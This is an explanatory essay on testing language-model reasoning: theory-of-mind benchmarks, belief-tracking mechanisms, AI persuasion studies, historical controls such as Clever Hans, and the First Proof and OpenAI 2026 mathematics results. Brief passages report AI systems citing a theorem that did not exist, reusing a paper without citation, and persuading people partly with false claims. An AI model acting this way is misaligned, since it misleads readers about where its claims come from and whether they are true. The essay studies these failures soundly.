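| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100.0% | 36.0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

With more effort, o3-mini became almost perfect on false beliefs but much worse on true ones, while its average stayed at about 64%. On a test with only false-belief questions, this would have looked like a large improvement. However, more effort helped the full o1 model with true beliefs. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, while the newest model de Haan tested, GPT-5, dates from August 2025.

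Models are also trained on psychologists' papers. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026) asked five models to predict how people would answer a harder task, in which Alice puts her violin in a blue container and goes out, and Beth rearranges the containers. Only 59–71% of people's answers favoured the blue container, depending on the version, because people's own knowledge of a situation affects what they expect others to think. GPT-5 predicted 80–85%. Published findings, such as that 80–90% of people choose the original container, appeared in 46–62% of its chains of thought, but just 15–21% mentioned this bias. GPT-5 seems to have relied partly on writers' conclusions about similar experiments, which led it to overestimate how well people do.

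### What a passed test can establish

Hu and colleagues think much of the dispute arises because researchers are asking two different questions. One is whether a model gives the same answers as people, and the other is whether it computes them in the same way. Studies that report success mostly address the first, while altered stories are meant to address the second. As an illustration, psychologists sometimes test whether an animal recognizes itself by putting a red dot on its forehead and showing it a mirror. The animal passes if it touches its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to pass by raising its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, but this would not make the test invalid for animals.

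This is also a good answer to Kosinski's dilemma. Ullman had already argued that a test can be valid for children and still be inconclusive for a model, because children have read far less and we have other reasons to think their minds work like ours. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, draw a similar lesson from animal research, where scientists spent decades designing controls to rule out explanations such as associative learning.

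Hu and colleagues also warn of "training away", in which a company updates its model with every example that critics publish, so the model passes those examples without reasoning any better. They recommend testing open models that no longer change, testing people on the same stories, and adding controls for other difficulties, such as understanding transparency. Turning puppet shows into text creates another problem, because readers expect every detail in a text to matter. If a story mentions that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in a transparent bag, readers may think that she has to rely on the label.

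Comparing computations, as they prefer, is difficult because psychologists do not agree on how people infer mental states. People may work backwards from a theory of behaviour, imagine what they would do themselves, or judge directly from visible cues. A model could also reason about beliefs in a way that no person does. It has still performed the inference if, across many kinds of story, its answer depends on what the characters saw.

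### Predicting a character and adapting to a partner

In all these tests, a model answers questions about a story. Dealing with someone also requires acting on a prediction of what they will do. In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to a partner. They had models play simple games with very simple partners and found that a model could do well at one and badly at the other.

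In rock-paper-scissors, if a partner has played rock 20 times in a row, a model may correctly predict "rock" and still play scissors, which loses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a gap between knowing and doing, in which a model's stated predictions are not a consistent guide to its actions.

A model's score in such a game does not prove how well it understood its partner. The model may predict its partner's next move correctly but choose the wrong reply, and so score poorly. A program that repeats whatever won last time can score well without representing the other player at all, since it will soon play paper every round against someone who always plays rock. A better test would change something the partner knows and check whether the model adapts before it loses a round.

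*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models can plan actions that make someone else believe something. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points higher than people, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 7 points lower, and the older Claude 3.5 Haiku about 55 points lower. So at least one 2025 model could do more than answer questions about beliefs, although planning in a set task is simpler than getting along with a partner whose aims may change.

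### How a model can keep track of beliefs

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, looked for the computation itself in three open models, including Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Natalie Shapira had also led the Clever Hans study. The team's stories all followed one template. For example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In outline, the model finds the answer like this:

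1. It marks each character, object and drink as first or second in order of appearance. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup together with the drink's own mark.
3. At the end of the question, it has the marks for the character and object in question. Attention looks back for the drink stored with the same pair and retrieves its mark, "second drink".
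4. Attention then looks back again, for the word that carries this mark, and retrieves "coffee".

To test this, the researchers used activation patching. They copied activations at the last token from a second story, in which Carla comes first and pours tea, into the original story. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases. Between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied activations evidently encoded "first drink", and the first drink in the original story was beer. A simple association between Carla and a drink would not produce this answer. Like the wrong word "moon" in the ABA task, it shows that the model was using something like a variable.

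So far, the characters do not see each other. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model forms another mark that links the two, then uses it to retrieve what Carla did and add that to what Bob knows. Without that sentence, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what Bob believes is in the cup, as the prompt instructs.

The experiments are convincing about the mechanism but less so about theory of mind. When Carla is asked about her own cup, her belief is true, so the first four steps would work just as well for the question "What did Carla pour?" The step with Bob is closer to social reasoning, but the story states who can observe whom. In Sally's story, the reader has to infer that someone outside the room cannot see a ball move. The main experiments also used only stories with two characters and two objects, and only those the model answered correctly. The team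 found the mechanism in a second set of stories too, but real conversations don't present characters and drinks in a fixed order.

### Whether persuasion requires a model of the listener

Persuading someone seems to require knowing what they believe and want. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again.

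AI systems changed people's ratings by 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers did, and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

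The advantage seems to have come mainly from quantity. AI replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. The limit also cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for only 75%, so false claims seem to have worked too.

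A persuader can send a stranger 37 claims without any idea of what that stranger thinks. It can also learn effective wording from examples of what has persuaded other people. Persuasive success alone is therefore not evidence of social reasoning, but it does not rule such reasoning out. Even the limited AI was as persuasive as trained champions, and it may have chosen its few claims to suit the listener.

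The comparisons between AI and people, and between fast and slow AI, don't vary what the persuader knows about the listener. A control that varied only this could settle whether the model's persuasive power depends on what it infers about the individual. Before the conversation, each listener would explain their view, and the model would choose its arguments based on that explanation. Half of the listeners would get the arguments chosen for them. The other half would get arguments chosen for someone else who had given the same rating for different reasons, with the same number of claims and the same length. If both halves changed their minds equally, the model's persuasive power did not depend on what it had inferred about the individual. If listeners were persuaded more by the arguments chosen for them, the next step would be to alter one of a listener's stated reasons and check whether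 the model's choice of arguments changed accordingly.

### Why social text gets too much credit

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving geometric shapes. Viewers described the shapes as having goals, intentions and even emotions. Hu and colleagues cite this as evidence that people find it hard not to attribute mental states, and Ullman compares it to seeing faces in clouds. People attributed mental states even to ELIZA, a chatbot that relied on a few keywords. A chatbot gives people far more cues of a mind than a moving triangle does, because its text is in the first person, answers what the reader has just written and may mention feelings.

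Social text is also harder to check than a proof. A reader can find a faulty line in a calculation, but if a program writes "You sound worried about letting your family down", the reader can only check it against their own state of mind. Most people can think of some way that the sentence is true. The reader then supplies the particular worry and credits the program with noticing it.

Ratings in the persuasion study may show something similar. People who talked about donations rated AI as more empathetic than professional fundraisers, and higher on all 14 questions about how it had tried to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these uniformly high ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. In the attitude experiments, people's impression that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (correlation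 0.05). If people judge the facts in a conversation this poorly, their feeling of being understood is not a reliable measure of social reasoning either.

Ullman concludes that researchers should start from a strong presumption that models do not have theory of mind. That is sensible advice for anyone judging a conversation by how it feels. It matters less for controlled tests, where the score depends on whether the answer changes with what Sally saw, not on anyone's impression of the model. Pang and colleagues add that the opposite habit of always preferring the simplest explanation may also be unjustified.

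## How to separate the model's reasoning from the writer's and the reader's

Controlled tests of this kind are much older than language models. In two earlier cases, people sincerely credited one party with another's knowledge, and researchers found the real source by controlling who knew the answer.

### Clever Hans and facilitated communication

In 1904 a Berlin horse called Hans was famous for seeming to read, spell, do sums and give the day of the week for a date, mostly by tapping his hoof. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst compared tests in which the questioner knew the answer with tests in which nobody present did. In the reading test without a knowing questioner, Hans saw a number on a card that no person could see. To test arithmetic in the same way, Pfungst and Hans's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so only Hans heard both.

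| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |

Hans was responding to the questioner's movements. People leaned forward slightly after asking a question and, without meaning to, jerked their heads up a little when Hans reached the right number of taps. In tests with large blinders, he was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he certainly could not.

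Hiding the answer from only the questioner was not enough. Hans gave the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates, but his keeper was present and knew those four answers. Von Osten's own tests had a different flaw. He thought Hans could hear questions people asked silently, so he blocked the supposed sound in 20 tests, and 95% of the answers were wrong, as he had predicted. In 28 tests where he thought the sound could reach Hans, every answer was right. When Pfungst repeated these tests, Hans gave some correct answers even with the sound blocked. Pfungst attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion.

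In facilitated communication, which spread in the United States in the early 1990s, a helper called the facilitator supports the hand or arm of a disabled person who is typing. Some people who had never spoken seemed to write fluent sentences this way. In 1993 Douglas Wheeler, John Jacobson and colleagues tested 12 autistic people with nine facilitators. They showed the autistic person and the facilitator pictures of familiar objects, sometimes the same and sometimes different, and asked the person to type what was in the picture. The only correct answers came when both had seen the same picture. When the pictures differed, the typing sometimes named the facilitator's picture.

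Hans's tests and this one both withhold the answer from everyone except the party being tested. Showing the client and the facilitator different pictures also reveals who supplied the answer. If the client sees a key, the facilitator sees a cup and the typed word is "cup", the facilitator supplied it.

A language model's answer could come from the training text, the prompt or the person who reads the output, so a test needs a separate control for each. Whoever scores the output has to know the answer, but should have no contact with the model during the test.

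### Controls for the reader

The simplest control is to fix the scoring rules before anyone sees the output. For the argument about Ana's key, the examiner could write down that a correct explanation must mention both that her keys are brass and that this key is hers. A reader then can't supply the second premise and credit the model with it. But the rules may rely on a wrong answer, as they might for the riddle about spelling "that", or may reject a good answer that nobody foresaw.

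Judges can also score texts without knowing whether a person or a program wrote them, or which program. This keeps a system's reputation from affecting its score, but it does not stop judges from filling gaps in the text. An examiner can test for this by mixing in answers that the model wrote to different questions, much as Wheeler's team showed different pictures. If judges find "You sound worried about letting your family down" just as perceptive when it follows a different person's message, they are reading the insight into it. The test works less well for general advice, which may suit both people.

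In mathematics, a program can replace the judge. In the programming language Lean, people or models write a statement and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. If a step is missing, Lean rejects the proof, even if the step seems obvious to a reader.

Lean checks only the statement it receives, though. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproved, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone translating it accidentally writes "every even prime greater than 2", the new statement is trivially true because there are no such numbers, and Lean will accept a one-line proof. A person has to notice that it is the wrong statement. Lean will also accept a proof that the model copied from a textbook.

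### Controls for the prompt and the training text

The question should not reveal the expected answer. "Is this statement true?" is better than "Prove this statement", which implies that the statement is true. The examiner should also ask each question once and publish every answer, so that nobody can select only the good ones. People still influence the result, because they choose the definitions in the question and may have improved the prompt on similar problems before the test.

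Examiners can keep the answer out of the training text by using a new problem or one whose solution nobody has published. The model then can't copy that solution, but it could still copy a very similar one or use methods learned from people.

### Deleting a premise

The remaining control tests the model directly by removing a fact that the conclusion needs. If the prompt says that all of Ana's keys are brass and that there is a key on the table, but not that the key is Ana's, the right answer is that nobody can tell what it is made of. The examiner has to allow that answer, or the model will have to guess. This differs from deleting a step in a chain of thought, which tests whether the model used its own written work.

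Reversing or replacing a premise, for example by making Ana's keys steel, is often more informative. A model that merely becomes confused will also change its answer, but is unlikely to give the right new one on many different problems.

Even if the model changes its conclusion correctly, this does not show how it reached that conclusion, because Block's table of conversations could also pass the test. The test also fails if the deleted fact follows from the other premises, because the model can reach the same conclusion without it.

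### An audit with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A model answers 100 short problems like the one about Ana's key and explains each answer. An examiner then applies the tests below in order, counting only answers that passed every earlier test.

| Test | Answers that pass |
|---|---|
| A lenient reader accepts the answer and explanation | 90 |
| A mechanical checker accepts them | 80 |
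| The model is also right after the names change | 70 |
| The model no longer gives the same answer after the examiner deletes a needed premise | 40 |

The reader accepted ten answers that the checker rejected, probably because the reader filled gaps in some of the explanations. The checker may also have rejected a few sound answers because of their wording. The ten answers that failed after renaming may have depended on familiar names, or the model may have made an unrelated mistake on its second attempt.

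In the last test, the model repeated 30 of the remaining 70 answers even though they no longer followed. The other 40 depended on the premise, which is evidence that the model used it for those answers.

The audit gives no credit for the 30 repeated answers, but the model may still have reasoned when it first gave them. It may have used the premise the first time and guessed the second time. It may also have known the missing fact already, since a model can still use "Paris is in France" after the examiner deletes it. Or it may have assumed that the questioner left something out by accident, as a cooperative human reader might. Using invented facts and warning the model that information may be missing would help to separate these explanations.

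One answer can have several sources, so the results don't show that the model did 40% of the reasoning and the reader 10%. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, had both a direct and a two-step path from Dallas to Austin. The order of the tests also affects the differences between their results, because an answer that would fail both the checker and the renaming test is counted only against the checker, which comes first.

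Some of the 40 changes may also have nothing to do with the missing premise. To check, the examiner can delete an irrelevant sentence instead. Suppose this changes 10% of the answers. If d answers really depend on the premise, and 10% of the others change anyway, then:

d + 0.1 × (70 − d) = 40

This gives d ≈ 37. With only 100 problems, the standard error of the original figure of 40 is also about five, so another set of similar problems could easily give 35 or 45.

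### First Proof

Mathematicians have applied several of these controls in First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems its contributors have solved but not published. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published the first batch of ten questions in *First Proof* and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. They wanted to distinguish solving a problem from finding its solution in the literature, which is difficult to do when systems are good at searching.

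That controlled the training text but not the prompt, since anyone could take part in any way. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that its staff sometimes suggested retrying promising strategies and asked the model to expand proofs after experts had commented. For some problems, people chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI also initially thought its proof for the second problem was probably correct, but later concluded it was wrong. OpenAI was open about all this, but outsiders still can't work out how much the staff contributed.

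For *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organizers ran the tests themselves. They gave four systems one attempt at each of ten new problems, with no human help. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the others were harnesses, which are programs that call models repeatedly and organize their work. Each solution had a random animal name when two or three experts judged it. The organizers published all 39 solutions, of which 17 passed. At least one system solved seven of the ten problems.

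The seventh problem, whether a certain geometric object could be shrunk to a point, shows the value of a neutral question. The mathematicians who posed it had spent two or three hours trying to prove part of what a positive answer would require before they looked for a counterexample and found one. All four systems gave a correct counterexample, but one system tried to prove the wrong answer to two other neutral questions. Beginning those questions with "Prove that" would have revealed the correct answers.

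Withholding the solution was less effective for the second problem, about Möbius bands, which are strips joined at the ends with a half twist. Richard Schwartz, who contributed the problem, had already solved a variant of it in a published paper. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his earlier solution could solve the new problem fairly quickly, but that someone who did not might need years. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof. One followed parts of the paper line by line and reused its labels without citing it. The model still had to translate the argument to a different kind of map, but Schwartz had supplied the central idea.

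The fifth problem provides much stronger evidence that a model did the reasoning. A harness called ProofCouncil solved it with a correct argument that differed from the human proof and established a stronger intermediate result. The methods may not all have been new, but nobody had published the combination that the problem required.

Blind expert judges caught several arguments that might have persuaded other readers. For the fourth problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the person who had posed the problem, but the paper did not contain it. More generally, the solutions often explained routine steps in detail but skipped over the hardest ones, where a trusting reader would have to supply the most reasoning.

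The judges could still fill small gaps. A solution passed with minor revisions if a judge was confident that any competent specialist could fix its errors without another review. This standard is reasonable for a mathematics journal, but it means a passing solution was not always complete. The animal names concealed only which AI system had written a solution, so they could not remove a general bias for or against AI.

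The systems had improved by the third batch, in October 2026. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems, and that ProofCouncil, a harness that used Astra and other models, solved nine. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run and Astra cost $36. ProofCouncil's advantage may come from the extra computation or from the procedure its designers wrote, so the two extra solutions should not be credited to Astra alone. With only ten problems, the difference could also be partly due to chance.

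In First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Separate scores are useful because a correct proof can rely heavily on someone else's work. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. First Proof also gave negative marks for wrong answers, so a system had a reason to leave a problem unanswered instead of submitting something that only looked like a proof.

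### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model, on 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had complete Lean proofs. A program had checked every step of those formal proofs, but the other results still depended on human readers to check them.

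The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two others (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). OpenAI revised another 14. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors that may be serious (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026).

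People also have to compare the formal statements with the original claims. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed the match for the whole release. The comparison is easier for some results than for others. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the spacing of prime numbers, is never zero where the real part of its input is greater than 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard definition from Lean's mathematics library. A specialist can check those nine lines against the claim without following the whole proof.

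In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the checked Lean proof supports the conclusion but does not show that the written argument is correct.

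Lean also cannot determine whether a result is new, an obvious question after GPT-5 found existing solutions to ten Erdős problems in 2025. Searching the literature can reveal an earlier proof, but an unsuccessful search does not rule one out. Even a new proof may consist mostly of known methods. The manuscript on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. If the proof is correct and nobody had combined them this way before, the model worked out how to join methods that writers had supplied.

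The source of the Navier–Stokes argument is also in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). A Lean proof could be valid under either account. To determine the source, independent investigators would need to examine the model's inputs and the records of its work.

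Such records are scarce for the October release. Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten proofs. Several mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of the questions itself, because those questions were too specific or contradicted what experts believed. Without the prompts, outsiders cannot tell whether a person suggested the question, the method or neither.

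OpenAI said it gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The 372 published groups of results equal about 9% of that number, but this is not a success rate, because some results are only partial solutions, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company published those it considered significant enough. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. That would help people judge how reliable the model is and which kinds of problem it can solve, though it would not make a checked proof any more correct.
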